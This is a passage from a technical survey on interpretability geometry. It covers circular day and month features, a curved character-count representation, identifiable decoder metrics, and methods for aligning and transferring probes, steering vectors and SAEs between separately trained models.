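One remedy is to use two charts. A chart is a region together with coordinates that vary continuously and never repeat within it. The first chart measures angles from 0 to 360 degrees and leaves out the point at 0. The second measures them from −180 to 180 and leaves out the point at 180. Together they cover the circle. For angles above 180 in the first chart, we convert to the second by subtracting 360. Averaging 350 and 10 degrees in the first chart gives 180, which is on the wrong side of the circle. In the second chart, the same points are at −10 and 10, and their average is 0, the correct answer. We therefore have to keep track of which chart each calculation uses and convert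 before it crosses that chart's edge.

The other remedy is to keep the cosine and sine, which have no jump. This takes two numbers instead of one, and they must satisfy cos² + sin² = 1, so most pairs aren't positions on the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday, for example, is 0.22 from the centre rather than 1. The midpoint between two opposite points is the centre itself, which has no angle. Neither remedy determines which point has angle zero or which direction is positive.

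### Curves that cross themselves

The curve (sin t, sin 2t) is a figure of eight. It passes through (0, 0) at t = 0 and again at t = 180 degrees, so a state at the crossing has two positions along the curve, and no chart or probe can determine which one is correct. Two prompts with these two values of t may still have different states because their other features differ, but the part of the state that represents this feature is the same for both.

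A third coordinate, cos t, removes the crossing, since it is 1 on the first pass and −1 on the second. A crossing in a two-dimensional plot may therefore be absent in the full space. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) simulated points that arrange themselves along a curve on a sphere. In three dimensions, the curve tended to cross itself and get stuck, so they recommend running the simulation in four. To check a crossing in a real model, one can measure the gap between the two strands using all dimensions and compare it with the spread of states at a single position.

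### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that no rotation or shift of the axes can split into parts that are independent or never occur together. They grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt states from one group at a time. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles were clearest when the first principal component was left out. That component measures overall intensity and changes the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

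They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it to calculate. For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the state at the day's token to the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They replaced the state's position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the state to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a prompt about the other day. When they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

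Later layers therefore use the day's position in this plane, but they may not add by rotating around it. If they did, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B is almost perfect when the answer falls within the same year and poor when it passes December. This failure may depend on the prompt or the scoring. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 144 month problems, 78 of which pass December, and it missed only one in total. They gave it credit whenever the correct month outscored the other months, even if some other word scored higher.

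### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

We can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so fitting a ring to the days of the week doesn't show that the points between them represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral represented "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday", and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the state about as far as clock times did. The researchers then steered the state along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, on prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less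 than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction that separated "late" from "early" prompts, and lay outside the ring's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

Steering around the ring at layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, with little effect near each day's position and rapid change in between. At layer 28, the change was smoother. This smoothness is weak evidence for a continuous representation, because layer 28 is near the output, where states are converted almost directly into token scores.

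Ordinary text didn't fill the gaps either. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, states for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by swapping the other six days into each excerpt and subtracting the average. The states then formed seven clusters, and the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. As prompts became more ambiguous between two days, the states moved towards the centre of the ring instead of along the arc.

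For days in this model, a label with seven values and a distance from the centre therefore seem to be better coordinates than an angle. Days are discrete, so the result may not extend to concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work.

### Counting characters along a line

Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a quantity with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict when a line will end, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

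The average states for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters.

A helix shows how both findings can hold. On the curve (cos t, sin t, t/10), the third coordinate determines t exactly. Moving half a turn along the curve from (1, 0, 0) leads to (−1, 0, 0.31). Raising only the third coordinate to 0.31 leads to (1, 0, 0.31), which is 2 away from that point. We can therefore read a curved feature well along a straight axis even when moving along that axis is the wrong way to change it.

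Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight ray would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. Second, the curve makes it possible to compare positions with a dot product. For two points on a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when their positions match. On a single axis, the dot product is just the product of two numbers, which does not peak when they match.

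Certain attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. Their query and key matrices rotate the curve for the count relative to a similar curve for the width. Before this rotation, the cosine between the probe directions for a count and a width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds as the end of the line approaches. Several heads use different offsets between count and width, and together they estimate how many characters remain in the line.

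### How SAE directions cut the curve into pieces

Gurnee and colleagues first found the count as separate features in a dictionary from a relative of the SAE. Ten features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. At most counts, two are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them, much as overlapping charts do. The ten features rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

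Dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors it. A continuous circle has no starting point, so a set of evenly spaced features could be rotated by any amount and cover it equally well. Some character-count features also split further. Three cover about 20 to 45 characters but respond differently depending on the line width. All three dictionaries came from the same method, so their agreement may partly reflect that method.

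### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Deleting the count's subspace from an early layer substantially raised the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. The control was deleting random subspaces of the same size.

A more specific test moves the state along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt that had reached 42 characters of a 50-character line, where the next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted. For a state a, they computed

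a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average state at count c. Making this swap within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token.

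These tests give good evidence that the model uses positions on the curve. To show that it uses the curve between known positions, we need a test like the one Gupta and colleagues ran, which compared small steps at an early layer with pushes of equal size off the curve.

### Distances that survive bending

The distances between points on a curve or surface may be fixed even if the coordinates along it are arbitrary. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* for models that generate each data point x from hidden coordinates z. A function f, called the decoder, maps z to x, apart from noise. If z is bent smoothly and reversibly, a decoder that undoes the bending generates the same data, so the data can't determine z.

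To measure distance through the decoder, take a small step dz. The output moves by J dz, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at z, and the squared length of that movement is

(J dz)ᵀ(J dz) = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz.

The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pulled-back metric, which converts steps in z into lengths in the data. A small step dz has length √(dzᵀG dz). The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

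Now let a second model use the coordinates w = A(z), and let K be the Jacobian of A. Both decoders give the same output, so the chain rule gives J = J′K, where J′ is the second decoder's Jacobian. The same step is dw = K dz in the new coordinates, and its squared length is

dwᵀ(J′ᵀJ′)dw = dzᵀ(KᵀJ′ᵀJ′K)dz = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz.

Every path therefore has the same length in both models. For example, let f(z) = (cos z, sin z). J has length 1 everywhere, so the distance from z = 1 to z = 2 is 1. With w = z², the same points are at w = 1 and w = 4. A step dw has length dw/(2√w), and adding up these steps gives √4 − √1 = 1, even though the coordinates differ by 3.

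The proof assumes that both models give exactly the same distribution of data, and that:

- the hidden coordinates fill a closed and bounded region, and the decoder is smooth
- the decoder is injective, which rules out curves that cross themselves
- J has full column rank, so every small step changes the output
- all the decoders under comparison reach the same set of outputs.

The results also depend on how one chooses to measure distance in the data. Syrota and colleagues also show that straight-line distances between hidden coordinates can be identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without curvature.

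The researchers tested the theory by training 30 models from different seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. Relative to their average, distances measured through the decoder varied less between models than straight-line distances did. The t-statistics for the difference were −8.64 for handwritten digits and −22.33 for faces, although the face model's decoder wasn't guaranteed to be injective. Part of this stability may come from measuring the decoder distances with eight decoders per model, since combining them reduces noise.

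### Why hidden layers of language models are harder

A language model has no decoder that turns one hidden state into a data point. We could instead use the later layers, which turn the state into scores for the next token, but it isn't clear how to measure distance between their outputs. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and changes among unlikely tokens may barely affect distances between probabilities.

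The later layers also combine the state with the states at other positions, so J and the distances change with the prompt. The other assumptions may fail too. For example, in a model that subtracts the mean before every layer, a step along the all-ones direction has no effect, so J lacks full rank.

Another problem is that retraining a language model could change the length of the path from Monday to Tuesday, even if the new model agreed with the old one on every prompt. The two models could still respond differently to hidden states that no prompt produces. The path probably crosses such states, since Gupta and colleagues found few natural examples between the days.

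Within a single model, more of the argument holds, because a symmetry changes J and the step together, so the length measured at the output stays the same. Gupta and colleagues measured a closely related quantity, the overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. The square of this size is the sum of the diagonal entries of JᵀJ. The size had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, so equal steps along the fitted curve don't have equal effects. A similar but weaker pattern in the output remained after they excluded the day names from the scores.

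## Matching the axes of separately trained models

Suppose coordinate 17 of one model rises when a text is in French. In a second model that differs only in its random seed, the same feature is as likely to be at any other coordinate as at 17, because training is as likely to produce a reordered copy of a model as the original. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared the axes of three separately trained ResNet-18 networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. Each network represents an image as 512 numbers just before its output. Across the images, same-numbered coordinates of two networks had an average correlation of 0.003. The distances between pairs of images had a correlation of 0.823, so the networks had similar geometry on unrelated axes.

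Let the rows of X and Y be two models' states for the same n inputs, with every column shifted to average zero. To convert between the models, we align them by choosing a class of maps and finding the map in that class that brings X closest to Y.

### Permutations

The strictest class of transformations only reorders the axes. It suits a layer of GELU neurons, because the architecture leaves only their order arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (2015) is an early attempt to match the units of separately trained networks one to one. The Hungarian algorithm can find such a matching from the correlations between units.

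Hidden units can also be matched by their weights instead of by correlations. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) represents each hidden unit as a list of its incoming and outgoing weights, and repeatedly matches every seed's units to the average of all seeds. This works in a network with one hidden layer because the inputs and labels are in the same order for every seed. In a deeper network, incoming weights can come from other hidden units, whose order is also unknown.

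If matched axes really correspond, matching network A to network B through a third network C should work as well as matching them directly. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) tested this by measuring the barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights. The barrier was higher after the indirect match, though it fell as the networks got wider. The paper suggests the matching algorithm may be part of the cause.

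A low barrier is weak evidence that neurons match. Brown and colleagues found that the barrier also falls as networks get wider when nobody reorders the neurons. Wide networks also tolerate averaging with a random network better than narrow ones do, so their low barriers may simply reflect robustness to noise.

### Rotations

A rotation suits the residual stream, where the symmetries are rotations. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². Because R preserves lengths,

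‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so R should make that trace as large as possible. A singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(S × VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, which gives

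R = UVᵀ.

Suppose two inputs have the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in the second (ignoring centring for simplicity). XᵀY has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 1. The solution R is a quarter turn with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and it converts both states exactly. The best permutation swaps the axes and gives (0, 2) and (1, 0), so the second state has the wrong sign.

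For more than two models, *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) rotates every model's states towards a common average. It first pads the narrower models' states with zeros so that all states have the same number of coordinates.

### General linear maps

Least squares gives the best linear map, M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, if the inverse exists. Such a map can connect models of different widths. It can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so a good fit shows that the second model's states can be predicted linearly from the first's, but it does not show that the two models' states have the same geometry.

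In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with a constant shift between small and large models of the same family, then ran the large model's later layers on converted states from the small one. For GPT-2 Small and Medium, the combined model's loss was 3.08, close to Small's own 3.07 but well above Medium's 2.77. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

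*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* compares the three classes on pairs of models trained from different seeds. The errors below are average distances between converted and actual states, divided by the diameter of the set of states. "Rotation" here includes a shift and a uniform change of scale.

| Pair | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
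| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Each class contains the one before it, so the error on the inputs used for fitting cannot rise from left to right. The errors here were measured on those inputs, so the small improvement from rotation to linear map may partly be overfitting.

### Why the test needs new inputs

All three classes can show agreement between unrelated models. When a neuron is compared with 512 others on 100 inputs, its best match has a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. With too few inputs, a linear map can fit any two models perfectly.

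Rotations can overfit too, even though they can't stretch anything. Suppose the two models' states were independent random points in 512 dimensions. With 512 points from each model, the best rotation would give a correlation of about 0.75 between the converted coordinates and their targets. With 5,000 points, the correlation would still be about 0.27. On new inputs, it would be zero in both cases.

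Li and Ni therefore fitted a rotation on half of their 10,000 test images and measured the correlation on the other half. The correlation was 0.813, and it was 0.902 for networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Fitting on anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the images barely changed the result. The conversion works even though the network's final ReLU prevents a rotation from being an exact symmetry here.

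When the data is text, each document should go entirely into one half. Neighbouring tokens have similar states, so splitting a document between the halves makes the test too easy.

### Shared reference inputs and unpaired translation

In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to avoid fitting a map. Their relative representations describe a point by its cosine similarities to the states of a few shared reference inputs, called anchors. With the anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (3, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.32). If a second model has the same three points but rotated, the cosines stay the same, so a component trained on one model's relative representations can run on the other's.

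Because the method uses cosines, its descriptions change when a model stretches its axes. It also needs anchors that span the space. With fewer independent anchors than dimensions, different directions can have the same description. Using the method still requires running the anchors through both models.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues removed that last requirement for models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained networks to translate one model's vectors into a shared space and then into the other model's space, without using any texts embedded by both models. One part of the training pushes the translated vectors to look like real vectors of the target model, and another requires a vector to return to its starting point when translated back. The method depends on the clouds of vectors having irregular shapes, because a round cloud would look the same after any rotation and the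 right one could not be determined.

### One rotation between Pythia models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, applied Procrustes to sparse autoencoders. It covers a transformer with about 104,000 weights that checks nested brackets, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with states of 512 numbers.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the states from one seed and ran it on the states from another seed, first directly and then after converting the states with one fitted rotation. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the states. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

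| Where the SAE ran | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, another seed | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, another seed | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70m, same seed, step 143,000 instead of 3,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The ranges cover different layers. On Pythia, the unconverted SAE did worse than the mean at every site from the end of the third block onwards. The last row shows that an SAE can also stop working on a later checkpoint of the same training run.

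McCann doesn't describe a held-out split, but overfitting can't explain much of the correlation. If each fit used all 65,536 Pythia tokens in the study, unrelated random states would give a correlation of only about 0.08.

A bigger problem is that good reconstruction doesn't establish that individual features correspond. McCann also gave the bracket model's SAEs Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, and they explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. Matching the mean and covariance was therefore enough for good reconstruction. The rotation may have restored reconstruction mainly by aligning the directions of high variance, without making the individual features correspond.

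Comparing feature activity is a more direct test. For the same tokens, an SAE feature's activity in two Pythia seeds had an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation. The rotation therefore makes the features partly correspond, but much less than we would expect from the reconstruction figures.

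The evidence also doesn't support McCann's description of the models as the same function in rotated coordinates. In a version of the bracket experiment where all seeds shared their input and output weights, McCann aligned the models as well as possible and removed matching components one at a time. The effects on the loss had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.69 between models, whereas rotated copies would have a correlation of 1.

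### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann goes further and claims that the rotations between seeds are uniform draws from all possible rotations. Symmetry would guarantee this if neither the starting weights nor the training favoured any axes, because a model and all its rotated copies would then be equally likely outcomes. Adam favours the stored axes, so for models trained with it, symmetry guarantees only that the order of the axes is random.

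The first piece of evidence is the distance from R to the identity matrix I, which leaves every point where it is. From the formula for Procrustes,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance from the identity matrix is about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. McCann's average was 31.99. But a random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace is about 1 and its distance is about √(2 × 511) ≈ 31.97. The middle 80% of McCann's distances ran from 31.94 to 32.03. A pure permutation can't have a negative trace, so it can't produce the distances above 32, but a permutation that also flips some signs can.

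The second is the spread of R's eigenvalues, which lie on a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. McCann compared them with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gaps were 0.007 to 0.010 for single rotations, with p-values near 1.

A permutation would also pass this test. A permutation splits the coordinates into cycles, and a cycle of L coordinates has L evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, which limits its gap from an even spread to about 7/512 ≈ 0.014. At these sample sizes, the test would reject only gaps above about 0.06. The test also assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to be spread apart, so a p-value near 1 is expected and adds no evidence.

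McCann's third measurement does separate the two cases. If the seeds differed only in the order of their residual stream axes, the distance from R to the nearest permutation would be zero. It was 29.6, which is good evidence against a simple renumbering.

The distance to the nearest permutation is weaker evidence that the fitted rotations are uniformly random. McCann attributes the drop from 32.0 to 29.6 entirely to picking the best of many permutations. In a uniformly random rotation, however, the largest of the 512 entries in a row averages about 0.135, which puts the nearest permutation at least 29.8 away. Allowing sign flips lowers that bound to about 29.6, so the result may depend on whether the search allowed them. If it didn't, the fitted rotations are slightly closer to permutations than uniformly random rotations would be.

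All three measurements also weight every direction equally, although low-variance directions contribute little to the fit. In those directions, R may mostly reflect noise, which looks random whatever the true relation between the models. Fitting a separate rotation to each half of the data and comparing the two rotations direction by direction would show how much of R the data determine.

### Decoder directions that match too well

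McCann reports another result that is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Without any alignment, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds had best matches with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If one seed's states were a random rotation of another's, the decoder directions that reconstruct them would be rotated too, and a direction's best match among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

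The encoder and decoder work in the same space, so rotating the states rotates both. McCann's explanation, that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, therefore can't be right as it stands.

Shared starting weights are a more likely cause. If every SAE began with the same random directions and many of them hardly moved, those directions would match across SAEs regardless of what the models had learned. McCann doesn't describe the SAEs' starting weights. Chen and colleagues measured how far SAE directions move in training and left out features that never activate, because these keep a cosine near 1 with their starting directions. The same concern applies to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all began from one seed.

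Starting each SAE from different weights would test the random-rotation account. If the account is right, the unaligned cosines should drop to about 0.16 and rise again once R converts the directions. If they stay near 0.9, the stored axes must have much more in common than McCann claims.

### What this means for special axes

Two models can differ by a large rotation even if each has special axes. Adam can produce a few outlier coordinates in every model, at different indices in each, and leave most features pointing in directions unrelated to any axis. McCann's measurements would hardly change if the models shared a few axes. Even if six of the 512 axes matched exactly after renumbering, the distance to the nearest permutation would fall by only about 0.2.

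McCann's results are for the residual stream and don't apply to MLP neurons. For those, a permutation is still the natural first guess, even if it matches the neurons only partly.

Developers can also give models common axes in advance. In Brown and colleagues' networks with shared frozen blocks, one network's later layers could use another's states without conversion and with a smaller loss of accuracy.

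### Moving probes, steering vectors and SAEs

Suppose a researcher has a probe w and a steering vector v for a source model, and has fitted maps in both directions:

source state ≈ M × target state + t

target state ≈ N × source state + s.

On the target model, the state is converted before the probe scores it, so the probe's new weights are Mᵀw and w·t is added to its constant. The steering vector becomes Nv, without the shift s, because it is a difference between states. An SAE needs both maps, with M and t applied before its encoder and N and s applied after its decoder. If the maps are rotations, N is Mᵀ, so a single fit gives both maps.

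Chen and colleagues moved probes for eight classification tasks from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, where they were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language transferred well to the 9B model for some languages and poorly for others. Transferred SAEs did worse, leaving up to 42% of the variance in the larger Gemma unexplained, partly because a 2B model's SAE can reach only as many dimensions as that model has. Using transferred SAEs as starting points for further training on the larger Pythia reduced the computation by 30% to 50%.

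McCann's evidence on steering is weaker. Three steering vectors, applied without conversion, changed the output of other Pythia seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the output of the seed they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show whether an effect reversed. The paper recommends rotating the vectors first but reports no results for doing so.

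### A transfer procedure

1. Run the same texts through both models and compare states at matching token positions. If the depths differ, choose the target layer whose states agree best with the source layer's, as Chen and colleagues did.
2. Divide the documents into three sets: one to fit the maps, one to choose among them and one for the final test.
3. Start by correcting only the mean, since a shifted mean alone can ruin an SAE's reconstruction. Then try a permutation, a rotation and a regularised linear map, and keep the strictest class that does nearly as well as the best on the second set.
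4. Convert the probe, steering vector or SAE feature with the formulas above.
5. Test it on the third set against the unconverted version, a random direction, a map fitted on wrongly paired inputs, and a probe or vector made directly for the target model.
6. For a feature, compare its activity token by token in both models, then strengthen it in each and compare the effects on the output.

The final test should include concepts that were not used in the fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of words and steers with others, after excluding test words that share a stem with a fitted word. Otherwise, success with "runner" might only reflect the fit on "running".

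Several results should count as failures, even when the fit looks good:

- The error is low on the fitted inputs and much higher on new ones, or the wrongly paired map does about as well.
- An SAE rebuilds the states, but its features are active on different tokens.
- A steering vector changes the output without moving the intended property, or does no more than a random vector of the same length.
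- Steering works only at a much larger strength. Least squares tends to shrink its predictions when the fit is noisy, so Nv may simply be too short.
- No linear map works on new inputs, although the models behave alike. Nielsen and colleagues' models with permuted clusters show that this can happen, and a more flexible map would then be hiding a real difference.

A successful round trip doesn't show that the maps match the two models' features. When Chen and colleagues sent Pythia-70M's states to Pythia-160M's space and back, Pythia-70M's loss rose only from 3.60 to 3.62. When they gave it states converted from Pythia-160M, its loss rose to 4.21. They had trained the maps to undo each other, and two maps can do that even if neither converts one model's features into the other's.
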